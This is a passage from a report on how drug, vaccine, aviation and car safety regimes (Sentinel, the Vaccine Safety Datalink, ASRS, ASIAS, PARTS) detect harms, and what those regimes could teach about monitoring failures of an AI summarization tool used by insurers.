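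In 2022 the FDA tried the method on three drugs, each with at least 25,000 new users. For semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, the search flagged nausea, vomiting and diarrhea, which are known side effects. It also flagged obesity and sleep apnea, which are common among the people who take it. The migraine drug erenumab produced an alert for headache, probably for the same reason. Investigators found little reason in the patients' histories to suspect the drug in another, seemingly more worrying alert, for a category of disease affecting the brain's blood vessels.

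Such searches are now routine, and the FDA had run them on eight products by December 2025. According to the assessment, two searches produced alerts that staff investigated as possible new signals and closed at the preliminary stage. So far, the method has rediscovered known side effects but has not revealed a confirmed new one. One reason may be that clinical trials had already exposed the common side effects of the drugs chosen. The search doesn't require a hypothesis about which harm to look for, but it can only find harms that have a diagnosis code in the tree.

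### Why more patients would rarely help

By law, the FDA can require a company to study a serious risk after approval only if it finds that adverse event reports and Sentinel's standard analysis system will not be sufficient. The agency therefore keeps a record of what Sentinel cannot do. In its two public assessments, together covering 2016 to 2024, the FDA found the system insufficient for 333 of 579 safety concerns (57.5%).

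The later assessment breaks down the causes for 2022 to 2024, leaving out searches for unspecified harms in pregnancy. One concern can have several causes. The table shows the main ones, along with sample size.

| Why Sentinel could not study the concern | Number of concerns |
|---|---|
| It lacked structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Available codes could not identify the condition adequately | 43 |
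| Nobody had validated a set of codes for it | 25 |
| The evidence was in free text, such as doctors' notes | 25 |
| The records did not follow patients for long enough | 25 |
| The study needed a link to another data source | 21 |
| The records did not show over-the-counter drugs | 9 |
| There were too few patients | 3 |

Most of these gaps come from using insurance claims as medical evidence. A claim shows that a patient had a blood test, but usually not the result. The records also cover short periods. Sentinel has 1.5 billion person-years of data from 405 million patients with medical and drug cover, an average of less than four years each, but a cancer may take much longer to develop.

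The figure of three probably understates the problem of sample size. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA used Sentinel for safety monitoring it had planned when approving 12 drugs. For seven of them, it was still tracking whether enough people would take the drug to make a study feasible. But recruiting more insurers would not help with the 60 concerns that required clinical details insurers do not have.

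An imprecise definition is especially damaging when the failure is rare. Suppose the 50 insurers search their million summaries for omitted facts, and the search wrongly flags one good summary in 1,000. Even if it finds all 10 real failures, they will be mixed in with about 1,000 false hits. If an update doubles the failure rate, the total will rise from about 1,010 to 1,020, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation of typically about 32 in either direction.

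The FDA can be strict about definitions for this reason. Eight of its concerns involved progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare and often fatal brain infection. Researchers had already validated a method for finding it in insurance claims, and about 90% of the patients the method flagged had the disease. The agency still wanted either a review of medical charts or a method developed in people with multiple sclerosis, the patients the drugs were meant for.

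To fill the clinical gaps, Sentinel's researchers built a second network that links insurance claims to electronic health records. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* (2024) describes its two parts, which cover 21 million and 4.5 million people. This network has more detail than the first but far fewer patients, which would make the rarest harms harder to detect.

Some of the missing evidence is in doctors' notes, which software must interpret before it can count events. In a project that began in 2021, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tested software that looks for specific events in these notes. On a scale where 1 means finding every case with no false hits, it scored 0.77 for suicide attempts but only 0.31 for sleep-related behaviors. Current language models can probably do better, but someone would still have to check their results against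 patient charts for each kind of event.

### A planned move to central storage

The FDA now intends to give up the distributed design. At a meeting on November 5, 2025, it told drug companies that the next version, Sentinel 3.0, would hold its data on a consolidated platform. Two weeks later, FDA staff said they would run analyses directly on the platform and rely less on outside experts.

FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026), a notice to potential contractors, proposes a single data broker that would acquire, de-identify and license records from many sources, and a government-owned platform to store them. In April 2026 the FDA presented a draft agreement on industry fees that includes a commitment to advance the new model. Meanwhile, the agency arranged a temporary contract with Harvard Pilgrim to support the existing system, according to Govly's *Award for Sentinel System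 Bridge Contract Services* (2026).

The agency's stated goals are efficiency and enough flexibility to respond to emergencies and new safety problems. It did not argue that distributed queries had given wrong answers. Clinical data can also be improved without central storage. In December 2025 the FDA acknowledged that the network of linked health records, which is itself distributed, had shown that better links and tools could fill many of Sentinel's gaps.

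Central storage would still make some work easier. Analysts could correct a definition and rerun a study at once, instead of sending every partner a new program to run. They might also be able to follow a patient from one insurer to the next. But a partner that has handed over its records can no longer decline a particular query. A health insurer might accept that from a regulator with a legal mandate, though a company whose records would be stored with its competitors' has more reason to object.

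### Weekly checks in the Vaccine Safety Datalink

In October 2025, Sentinel's main database was still incomplete for 2024, and possibly 2023, because partners update their records at different times. The FDA can use a smaller subset with fresher data when it needs a quick answer, as it did during a 2023 shortage of the cancer drug methotrexate. But a new vaccine can reach millions of people within months, so its safety monitors need to check the evidence continually.

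The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 specifically to study vaccine safety, working with several health care organizations that had both vaccination and medical records for their members. At first, they sent the CDC copies of their data each year. In the early 2000s they switched to a distributed system, the opposite of the change the FDA is now planning. Each site keeps its own files in a standard format and runs programs that the CDC or another site sends.

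This arrangement made rapid surveillance possible. Before monitoring begins, researchers choose a vaccine, a short list of possible harms and the period after vaccination in which each harm counts. Sites update their records every week. The researchers then compare the number of events with the number in a comparison group or the number expected from past rates, using a sequential test that accounts for repeated checks. If the result crosses the test's threshold, they investigate before drawing any conclusion.

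The method's best-known success concerns a single-injection vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox) that entered the US market in 2005. By February 2008, the researchers had preliminary evidence that toddlers who received it had twice as many febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever) as those who received the varicella vaccine as a separate injection. The CDC's vaccine advisers promptly withdrew their preference for the combined vaccine.

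Klein and colleagues (2010) confirmed the result in *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*. They compared about 83,000 toddlers who had received the combined vaccine with about 376,000 who had received separate injections on the same day. The combined vaccine caused about one extra seizure per 2,300 doses, or about 36 in the group of 83,000, and these clustered seven to ten days after vaccination. A single clinic would probably not have noticed the increase, especially as febrile seizures are fairly common in toddlers and rarely cause lasting harm.

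Nine of the ten early signals proved false, according to *Active Surveillance for Adverse Events* (Yih et al., 2011). The paper reviews three years of monitoring at eight organizations with 9.2 million members, during which researchers followed five vaccines and five to seven possible harms for each.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain so many false signals. Checking five vaccines for five to seven possible harms each takes 25 to 35 tests. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two false signals would be normal. Yih and colleagues traced the others to problems such as unreliable background rates, unsuitable comparison groups, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and coding errors.

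Nine of the network's ten signals over three years were false, which was manageable because the researchers could examine each one internally before warning the public. They could check whether events clustered at a plausible time after vaccination, try another comparison group and read the medical charts. A network with the same record but no such checks would have issued nine false warnings.

The seizure finding was still affecting policy in 2025. That September, the CDC's advisers voted to stop recommending the combined vaccine for children under four, and the CDC adopted the change in October. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has been looking for other sources of vaccine-safety data. Seitz and Tahir (2026), in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records*, reported that he hoped to obtain records through state organizations that help health systems exchange them. One cooperating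 nonprofit in Nebraska had received millions of dollars in federal money. In October 2026, HHS (2026) announced wider actions to identify and investigate vaccine injuries.

The FDA also runs its own program, BEST, for vaccines and other biological products. It links to 37 state and local vaccination registries, which helps when people get a shot at a site that does not bill their insurer. Between 2022 and 2025, 19 of its studies contributed to regulatory decisions, two of them to changes in safety labels.

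### Data models in Europe and open science

A network that spans several countries has a harder translation problem because the countries' health systems use different codes. Sentinel's common data model gives partners the same tables but largely keeps the original US codes inside them. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international research community, maintains a model called OMOP that also translates local codes into a standard vocabulary. A researcher can then write one definition of a heart attack and run it on records from Spain and South Korea. Researchers have to check the translation because it can lose distinctions that mattered in the original records.

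DARWIN EU, which the European Medicines Agency launched in 2022, also uses OMOP. *Navigating Non-interventional Post-authorization Studies in East Asia* describes it as a newer counterpart to Sentinel. It evaluates both the safety and the effectiveness of medicines. Its coordinating center at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam sends studies to data partners across Europe, which return combined results. Such a network can also work without a regulator at its center, as OHDSI does. OHDSI's software is free, and data holders can decide study by study whether to take part. Schuemie and colleagues' research on negative controls came out of the OHDSI community.

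### What carries over to AI

The 50 insurers could copy Sentinel's query procedure almost unchanged if they stored their summaries, model versions and appeal results in matching tables. AI deployers have one advantage over drug regulators, because software can log every use of an AI tool with the exact input and output, while a pharmacy record shows only that a patient collected a drug, not whether the patient took it.

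The records are a bigger obstacle. Sentinel started with data insurers already had, recorded in the codes the whole US health system uses for billing. Any insurer that pays for a drug and a later hospital stay can connect the two. No similar business need has led to a standard code for "the summary left out a decisive fact". Sentinel most often fails when the evidence is in free text or when codes cannot capture the condition, and without a standard code, most AI failures would fall into those two categories. A language model could read the files behind each insurer's firewall and return only a count, but the example of the million summaries shows how accurate it would have to be.

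AI products also change much faster than drugs. A drug keeps the same active ingredient for decades, so data that arrive a year late still describe the product on sale. The insurers might replace their model several times in a year, so they would need something closer to the Vaccine Safety Datalink's weekly updates. Each new version would also start with few uses and no history. Comparing two versions used during the same weeks would avoid some of the errors caused by old background rates.

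Sentinel also has a legal mandate and steady funding, partly from drug company fees. An AI network would have neither unless a government or the members provided them. The money would have to cover investigations as well as queries. If nine out of ten early signals are false, as they were for vaccines, members must be willing to check the records behind a count to find out what happened.

An AI network would need passive reporting as well as queries. Sentinel's analysts measured the beta-blocker risk only after a published report about one infant, and their open-ended searches have not yet confirmed a new harm.

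## Confidential reports from pilots and controllers

Networks that query health records work best when someone has already described the harm to look for. In US aviation, many such descriptions come from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected accounts of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers for 50 years. ASRS relies on passive reporting and, unlike Sentinel, centralizes what it collects. The reports go to NASA, which normally removes the identities of everyone involved before sharing them.

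### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in bad weather. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

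The other airline was United. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, told the pilots' association AOPA in the interview *Safety through confidentiality* that United had also told the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). She said the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

The FAA started its own reporting program in 1975 and had received no reports after six months. Connell recalls that the airline pilots' union told the agency it could not be the one to receive reports. Pilots who reported a mistake to the FAA would have been confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which studied human error in aviation and had no power to punish pilots. ASRS began operating in April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

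### One report, from filing to alert

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report after misunderstanding a controller while flying in California. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's message, so Accascina took "remain clear" as "you are cleared" and clipped the corner of the controlled airspace around a major airport. Nothing happened, but the same garbled phrase could mislead another pilot in worse conditions.

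Anyone can file a report, which takes about 30 minutes. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) counts 9,881 reports in April 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent half of them, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, flight attendants 15% and controllers 3.5%.

Most reports now reach NASA through an employer. NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year in its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the paperwork involved, and airlines would forward 107,100 of them. The airlines already collect safety reports from their staff and send NASA selected fields electronically, so nobody has to write the same account twice. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

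According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts then read each report within five working days. They have at least ten years' experience in a field such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance (NASA, 2021), and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts. In a case like Accascina's, they might have both the pilot's and the controller's version of the conversation.

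The report form has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details, so an analyst can call about anything unclear. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip and destroys the original report, so it no longer has a name that anyone could steal or demand.

The details of a report can reveal who was flying even after the name is removed, so analysts decide case by case which details to delete and which ones matter for safety. In published reports, they often replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". According to the FAA, until 1995 they also removed the make and model of the aircraft. That would have made it harder for outside researchers to find a fault in one type of plane. An AI scheme would likewise have to decide whether to remove the name and version of a model.

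NASA categorizes every report but analyzes only some of them in detail. In 2018, about 7% reached the public database. Anyone can search it, and a monthly newsletter prints excerpts for pilots to learn from.

When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends the responsible airport, manufacturer or FAA office an alert with identifying details removed. It issued 52 alerts in April 2026, about one for every 190 reports. ASRS has no authority to order a repair, and many recipients do not reply. An earlier edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives annual response rates of 24% to 36% for 1999 to 2006. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without telling NASA.

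### What the penalty waiver covers

Reporters have two legal protections. The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the agency learns of a violation another way, such as from a controller who saw the aircraft on radar, it can waive the penalty for a reporter who meets set conditions. This kind of legal rule is called a safe harbor.

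Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the person broke a rule. But it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the person's certificate, meaning their license, if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offense, an accident, or an action under the law on re-examining license holders (49 U.S.C. § 44709) that "discloses a lack of qualification or competency".
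- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of federal aviation law or regulations during the five years before the event.
- The person proves that they completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

These terms do not apply to air traffic controllers covered by a separate reporting program. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with names included. Crime reports go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accident reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA.

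The waiver limits only the FAA, so it does not prevent lawsuits. But because accidents are excluded, the reports mostly cover near misses and harmless violations, which seldom give anyone grounds to sue.

The ten-day limit encourages people to write while they still remember the details. A pilot who is unsure whether the FAA noticed a mistake also has good reason to file. But the waiver can't be everyone's motive, since Connell says about 42% of reports don't involve a broken rule.

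### Fixes that began with a report

In August 2013, ASRS received complaints about glare from the new Ivanpah solar plant in the California desert, where more than 170,000 movable mirrors direct sunlight at three towers. *Evaluation of glare at the Ivanpah Solar Electric Generating System* (Ho, Sims and Christian, 2015) quotes a pilot who briefly could not scan part of the sky for other aircraft, and a controller who wrote that pilots complained about the brightness every day. The controller's report covered many events that the pilots may never have reported.

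The complaints did not enter the state energy regulator's proceedings on the plant until March 2014. The next month, Ho and colleagues flew around the site in a helicopter and found the cause. Mirrors on standby were aimed beside the towers instead of at them, and the light they reflected could leave an after-image in a pilot's vision from up to six miles away. The FAA sent pilots a warning in May.

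The operators then spread out the aim of the standby mirrors at two of the three towers and kept fewer mirrors on standby. After a second flight in July, Ho (2014) reported a low risk of after-images, though the glare still seemed bright enough to cause complaints. The risk was also low at the tower where the aim had not changed, and the second flight was closer to noon, so it is hard to say how much the new aim helped. AOPA reports that complaints eventually decreased after the operators repositioned the mirrors.

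Other fixes are smaller. After a 2023 alert about confusing pavement markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport replied that the area met standards but that it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that nobody would mistake the pavement for an active taxiway. An inspection against the rules would have missed the problem. Another alert that year led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The agency promised a correction.

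Pilots could report the glare from mirrors on standby without anyone first listing it as a possible danger. Reporters can also explain what they saw, heard and believed at the time, which often points to the cause. NASA acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents this reporting has prevented.

### Why more reports may not mean more danger

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the fall does not show that flying became safer. The report counts have no denominator, and even dividing them by the number of flights would not correct for changes in people's willingness to report.

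Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a New York Times analysis that found near misses in the database had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper could not tell whether safety had worsened or people were reporting more. A low count is just as ambiguous. The Flight Safety Foundation describes countries where pilots and controllers could lose their jobs after two aircraft come too close together. The recorded rate of such events there is probably zero, but the real rate is unknown.

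Some groups of workers are also more willing to report than others, and some people may write mainly to reduce their own blame. NASA does not verify their accounts. The FAA notes, for example, that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. It advises against using ASRS data to work out distributions or trends, but considers the reports potentially very effective for identifying hazards.

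NASA also surveyed people in aviation about safety events, but the survey did not produce usable rates either. The National Academies found flaws in its design and recommended against using its public data to calculate rates or trends. Automated flight data, which airlines now pool through a neutral body, are better suited to calculating them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Pilots usually know when they have had a close call, and a controller may have seen it too, but a claims examiner who reads a fluent summary with a fact missing may not notice the omission. An examiner who does notice cannot say why the tool left the fact out, whereas Accascina could explain exactly how the misunderstanding arose. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, points out that the causes of an AI system's behavior are difficult to work out from what people can observe,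 and that failures depend heavily on the setting, the data and the components. Analysts would often need logs as well as the examiner's account.

The incentives differ too. Pilots value the FAA's waiver because they could lose their licenses and the agency might learn of the violation anyway. An examiner who trusts a bad summary probably hasn't broken a rule that carries a penalty a regulator could waive. The insurer's main worry is a lawsuit from the claimant, which an FAA-style waiver would not prevent.

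Removing names may also protect an AI deployer less well than it protects a pilot. Many thousands of pilots use the same airports and aircraft, but if only 50 insurers use a tool, a competitor could guess which one had the problem from an unusual claim or file format.

Accascina supports an ASRS-like approach for a proposed exchange of AI incident findings. Justin Philip Flores, a reader, objected in a comment on the article that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies immunity. Flores added that controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft without waiting for a report, while a body that relied on AI companies to volunteer evidence would have no independent view. Accascina agreed this was a good point and replied that the exchange would at least provide a common system of record where none exists.

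A stronger reply is that an AI scheme could rely on employees instead of asking companies to report their own failures. NASA describes ASRS reports as coming from individuals, not businesses, even when an airline forwards them. Turri likewise suggests a de-identified channel through which engineers and whistleblowers could describe AI failures in detail without fear of repercussions. Like pilots, they could report near misses, where there is no injured party to sue. Turri also wants a mandatory federal repository of reports that officials can investigate, which goes well beyond ASRS.

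Such a scheme would not need people to notice or report most failures. With 10 serious failures a year and the ratio of 300 to 1 used earlier, the 50 insurers would have 3,000 near misses. If examiners notice one in ten, and report one in ten of those, analysts would still receive 30 accounts a year. The analysts might well see that scanned attachments kept coming up, and the insurers could then check their own records to find out how often the tool fails on them. But examiners could not report a kind of omission they never notice, however safe they felt about reporting.

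Employers would still have a lot of influence, because an examiner could hardly describe a bad summary without using information from a confidential claims file. If airlines stopped forwarding reports to ASRS and nobody filed directly instead, its yearly intake would fall from about 126,000 reports to 18,900. But even a system much smaller than that can be useful. ASRS received only about 400 reports a month in its early days, and NASA credits it with considerable input into a 1981 rule that bars airline crews from nonessential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight.

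## Competitors' flight and car data held by a neutral body

Pilots can report only what they notice, but an airliner's recorders run on every flight, including uneventful ones. Analysts can therefore use the recordings to calculate how often a problem occurs, which they can't do from written reports alone. US airlines send their recordings to a trusted third party, which combines them and shows each airline how it compares with the rest of the industry. Carmakers have since copied the arrangement.

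### How airlines came to pool their recordings

An airliner records its speed, altitude, position and control settings throughout a flight, and many of its warnings to the crew. Airlines with flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programs routinely collect these data and search them for events such as an approach flown too fast. The Flight Safety Foundation counted 20 US airlines doing this in 2008, but until that year none had a robust way to compare its results with the industry's. An airline whose crews kept getting terrain warnings at one airport could not tell whether its own procedures were at fault or whether every airline had the same trouble there.

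NASA first tried to solve this problem without moving the data. In its prototype, the Distributed National FOQA Archive, each airline kept its recordings on its own server, and analysts ran queries across all the servers. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry chartered a new program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a nonprofit that runs an aviation research center for the FAA, operates the program. According to MITRE, four airlines agreed to share data at the start, and 46 now do, covering more than 99% of US airline operations.

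MITRE removes identifying details from the airlines' data and combines them with other sources. The sources ASIAS lists include safety reports from flight crews, mechanics and controllers, as well as public data on traffic and weather. An analyst who finds a cluster of warnings can then look up the weather and the positions of other aircraft at the time.

Governance agreements with the airlines allow MITRE to use the data only for information sharing, under the direction of an executive board with members from both the FAA and the industry. ASIAS looks for patterns and does not evaluate individual events. Federal rules also prevent the FAA from using an airline's FOQA data to penalize the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

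### Measuring an airline against the average

ASIAS's *History* dates the first benchmarks to 2010. Analysts produce a benchmark by defining an event the same way for every airline, counting how often it occurs and dividing by the number of flights. Each airline then sees its own rate beside a de-identified rate for the industry.

Suppose an airline has six terrain warnings per 10,000 arrivals at some airport, while the industry has two. The airline should probably look at its own procedures. If every airline has six, the approach itself may need to change, and no single airline can change it. The first ASIAS study, completed in 2008, was about terrain warnings and led the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, to adopt three safety measures.

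It is harder to say how many accidents the program has prevented. In the fall of 2007, just as ASIAS was starting, the same group reported that the rate of fatal airline accidents had dropped by 83%, so the program cannot account for that improvement. By 2013 ASIAS had shown some benefits, but the FAA's safety inspectors still had limited access to it.

A reassuring benchmark can also hide a danger, as it did at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners instruct pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Near Reagan National, they issued 13.9 such commands per 10,000 flights between February 2020 and February 2025, well below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257.

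### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of January 29, 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342 was about to land at Reagan National when it collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on a published route that followed the river's east bank and crossed the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter over the shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glide path, and the gap shrank farther out over the water.

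The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated what data about this danger had existed beforehand. The table summarizes some of the sources described in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Data on the area around the airport | Who could use them | What they contained |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | The airlines and ASIAS | About 18 close calls a year between airplanes and helicopters |
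| Collision-avoidance commands on flight recorders | Each airline for its own flights, and ASIAS | 78 commands caused by helicopters in 2021–2024 |
| Radar data in an FAA system that screens for risky encounters | The FAA and ASIAS | 15,214 cases of an airliner and a helicopter within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 |
| Radar tracks in an FAA system used mainly to study traffic efficiency | The FAA | 348 cases of an airplane and a helicopter within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 |
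| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None near the airport |

Many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine, because radar cannot show whether a helicopter crew had the airplane in sight and was deliberately keeping clear, which the rules allowed. But in 85 of them the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Airliners made 944,179 takeoffs and landings in that period. The FAA could have found encounters this frequent in its own radar data, without a large network.

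The FAA had not used its traffic-efficiency data to track close encounters or helicopters flying too high. ASIAS had access to the screening system's radar data but did not actively monitor it. PSA Airlines reviewed its own recordings and the ASIAS benchmarks, which arrived three to six months late, but could not see the radar data on close encounters.

The recordings that PSA and ASIAS did review had a gap near the runway. To avoid false alarms in busy airspace, collision-avoidance systems give no commands to a descending airplane below 900 feet. They still warn of nearby traffic at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not save those warnings for later analysis. ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk near bridges north and south of the airport, where airplanes fly higher, but the same method could not detect it closer to the runway, where the collision happened.

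The FAA's screening system flagged 874 encounters around the airport for human review between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. According to the NTSB, the reviews were subjective and mostly about whether anyone had broken a rule. A claims examiner who checked only whether colleagues had followed procedure could miss an AI tool's mistakes in the same way.

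The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no program for monitoring flight data from its helicopters. Defense Department policy required one, but the Army had no funding for it. After the collision, analysts examined 13 months of radar tracks and found that about half of the helicopter flights on that part of the route had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

### Warnings that led nowhere

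Some people had recognized the danger without this analysis. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, the airport's controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving the route or removing the section beside the airport. Senior FAA managers did not adopt the idea and, members recalled, never explained why.

The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because its charting rules reserved the term for hazards on the ground. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the accident included the FAA's failure to act on recommendations, the position of the route, and the failure to regularly review the route and the available data.

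Nobody had analyzed the most useful data, and the FAA had turned down the people who already knew about the hazard. Better data sharing would have addressed only the first of these failures. ASIAS could give the FAA evidence but had no power to move a helicopter route. After the collision, the FAA restricted traffic there immediately and took that section of the route off its charts six weeks later.

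A general duty to review hazards would not have been enough either. An FAA order already required annual reviews of helicopter route charts, but the agency could not show investigators that anyone had reviewed Washington's. A pooling scheme for AI would need a more specific duty. If the third party found that the insurers' tool was dropping facts from scanned attachments, it would have to tell the developer and every insurer using the tool. The developer would then have to reply by a set date with a fix or its reasons for refusing one, and someone outside the company would have to check that it had done so.

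Anonymity made it harder to act on the warnings. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system reacted to a helicopter without the same equipment, the helicopter's crew might never find out. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off these systems. Analysts later tried to identify the other aircraft in 366 such events near the airport but could do so confidently in only 123. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA notify everyone involved while the data are still available. An AI network could notify the members involved without publishing names if the third party kept a confidential way to contact the member behind each record.

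Even after the accident, investigators had trouble getting a consistent count of close encounters. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that the first ASIAS estimates conflicted with later ones. There was no standard definition of a close encounter, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA write one and publish a database of these events. Because of the confidentiality rules, ASIAS gave the investigators only summaries of the reports that pilots and controllers had filed through their employers' programs.

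### Matching cars to crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, modeled a similar partnership with carmakers on ASIAS. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* describes the program, known as PARTS, which began in 2018 and now has 11 carmakers. They voluntarily send data to MITRE and may leave at any time. The Department of Transportation pays the full cost. NHTSA and the carmakers have one vote each, and every decision requires consensus, so any member can block a study.

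Members can compare their own vehicles with the group average. The published studies cover whole classes of vehicle, such as small SUVs, and include a class only if at least three carmakers supplied data on it. With only two, each could subtract its own numbers from the total to work out its rival's.

PARTS studies driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking. Carmakers know which features each car had when it left the factory but do not learn of every crash, and police crash reports usually omit those features. Both record each car's unique vehicle identification number, which MITRE used to match data on 98 million cars, from model years 2015 to 2023, with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. The result was a set of 7.7 million cars that had been in crashes and whose equipment was known.

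The insurers could copy this method if their tool gave every summary a reference number and whoever decides appeals recorded that number. A third party could then match the model version used for each summary with the outcome of the claim. Without a shared number, someone would have to match the records by name or date, which is less reliable and exposes more personal information.

### How much automatic braking helps

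PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives the partnership's most recent estimate of how well automatic braking works. The researchers counted how many cars with and without it ran into the back of another vehicle. But they had no direct denominator for a crash rate, because they did not know how far each car had traveled.

They used a second type of crash in place of mileage. Automatic braking cannot stop another driver from hitting your car from behind, but this is likely to happen more often the more you drive. The number of cars hit from behind therefore gives a rough measure of how much each group drove. The linked records supplied both this count, which served as the denominator, and the number of cars that hit someone, which was the outcome.

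Figures in a follow-up study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), show how the method works. About 20.8% of the cars that hit another vehicle from behind had automatic braking, compared with 37.9% of the cars that were hit. Comparing the odds gives the reduction in crashes:

*1 − (20.8 ÷ 79.2) ÷ (37.9 ÷ 62.1) ≈ 0.57*

This simple calculation suggests that automatic braking prevents 57% of such crashes. That is probably too high, because cars with the feature tend to be newer, and newer cars have fewer crashes for other reasons. The 2025 study adjusted for model year, driver age, weather, speed limit and other factors, and estimated 49.1%. The table shows its estimates by injury severity.

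| Rear-end crashes counted | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval | Crashes by cars with automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% | 115,223 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% | 8,375 |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% | 1,064 |

The estimates are less certain for rarer outcomes. When the researchers tried to analyze fatal crashes alone, there were too few for a stable result, even in data on 98 million cars. They plan to use a national database of fatal crashes instead.

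The braking systems also appear to be improving. The estimated reduction in all rear-end crashes rose from 45.5% for cars of model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for those of 2021–2023. Systems that brake for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the crashes they are meant to prevent by only an estimated 8.5% (confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%).

The largest gap in the data is whether automatic braking was switched on at the time of the crash. The researchers knew only whether the car had left the factory with it. They also grouped different manufacturers' systems together, though these vary in quality. Police reports can be incomplete, and states record crashes differently.

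Using cars hit from behind to measure exposure has drawbacks too, especially for crashes where a single car leaves the road. These happen more often in rural areas, where rear-end collisions are less common. In June 2025, PARTS published a study that used actual mileage for two classes of vehicle, taken from the cars' data connections and dealers' records. The partnership says the results support its choice of control crashes.

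The August 2026 follow-up looked for conditions in which automatic braking might work less well. Among drivers aged 75 and over, 31.5% of the cars that hit another from behind had the feature, about 1.5 times the share for all ages. Older drivers are more likely to own equipped cars, but that explains only part of the difference, because among cars hit from behind, the equipped share for older drivers was 1.2 times the share for all ages. Equipped cars were also overrepresented in crashes on curves and on ice or snow. These results are only signals, and the snow result, for example, might partly reflect regional differences in how many cars have the feature.

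The confidentiality rules limit what anyone outside the partnership can learn from these studies. In the 2025 study, the researchers combined some model years to keep the results anonymous. A car buyer can learn that automatic braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, but not which manufacturer's system is worst. AI developers might like a similar arrangement, but it would be less useful to a deployer choosing between their products.

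### Crash reports required by law

NHTSA also has a compulsory scheme, which names the company responsible. Since 2021 a standing general order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, and of cars with driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into monthly reports if they cause more than $1,000 in property damage.

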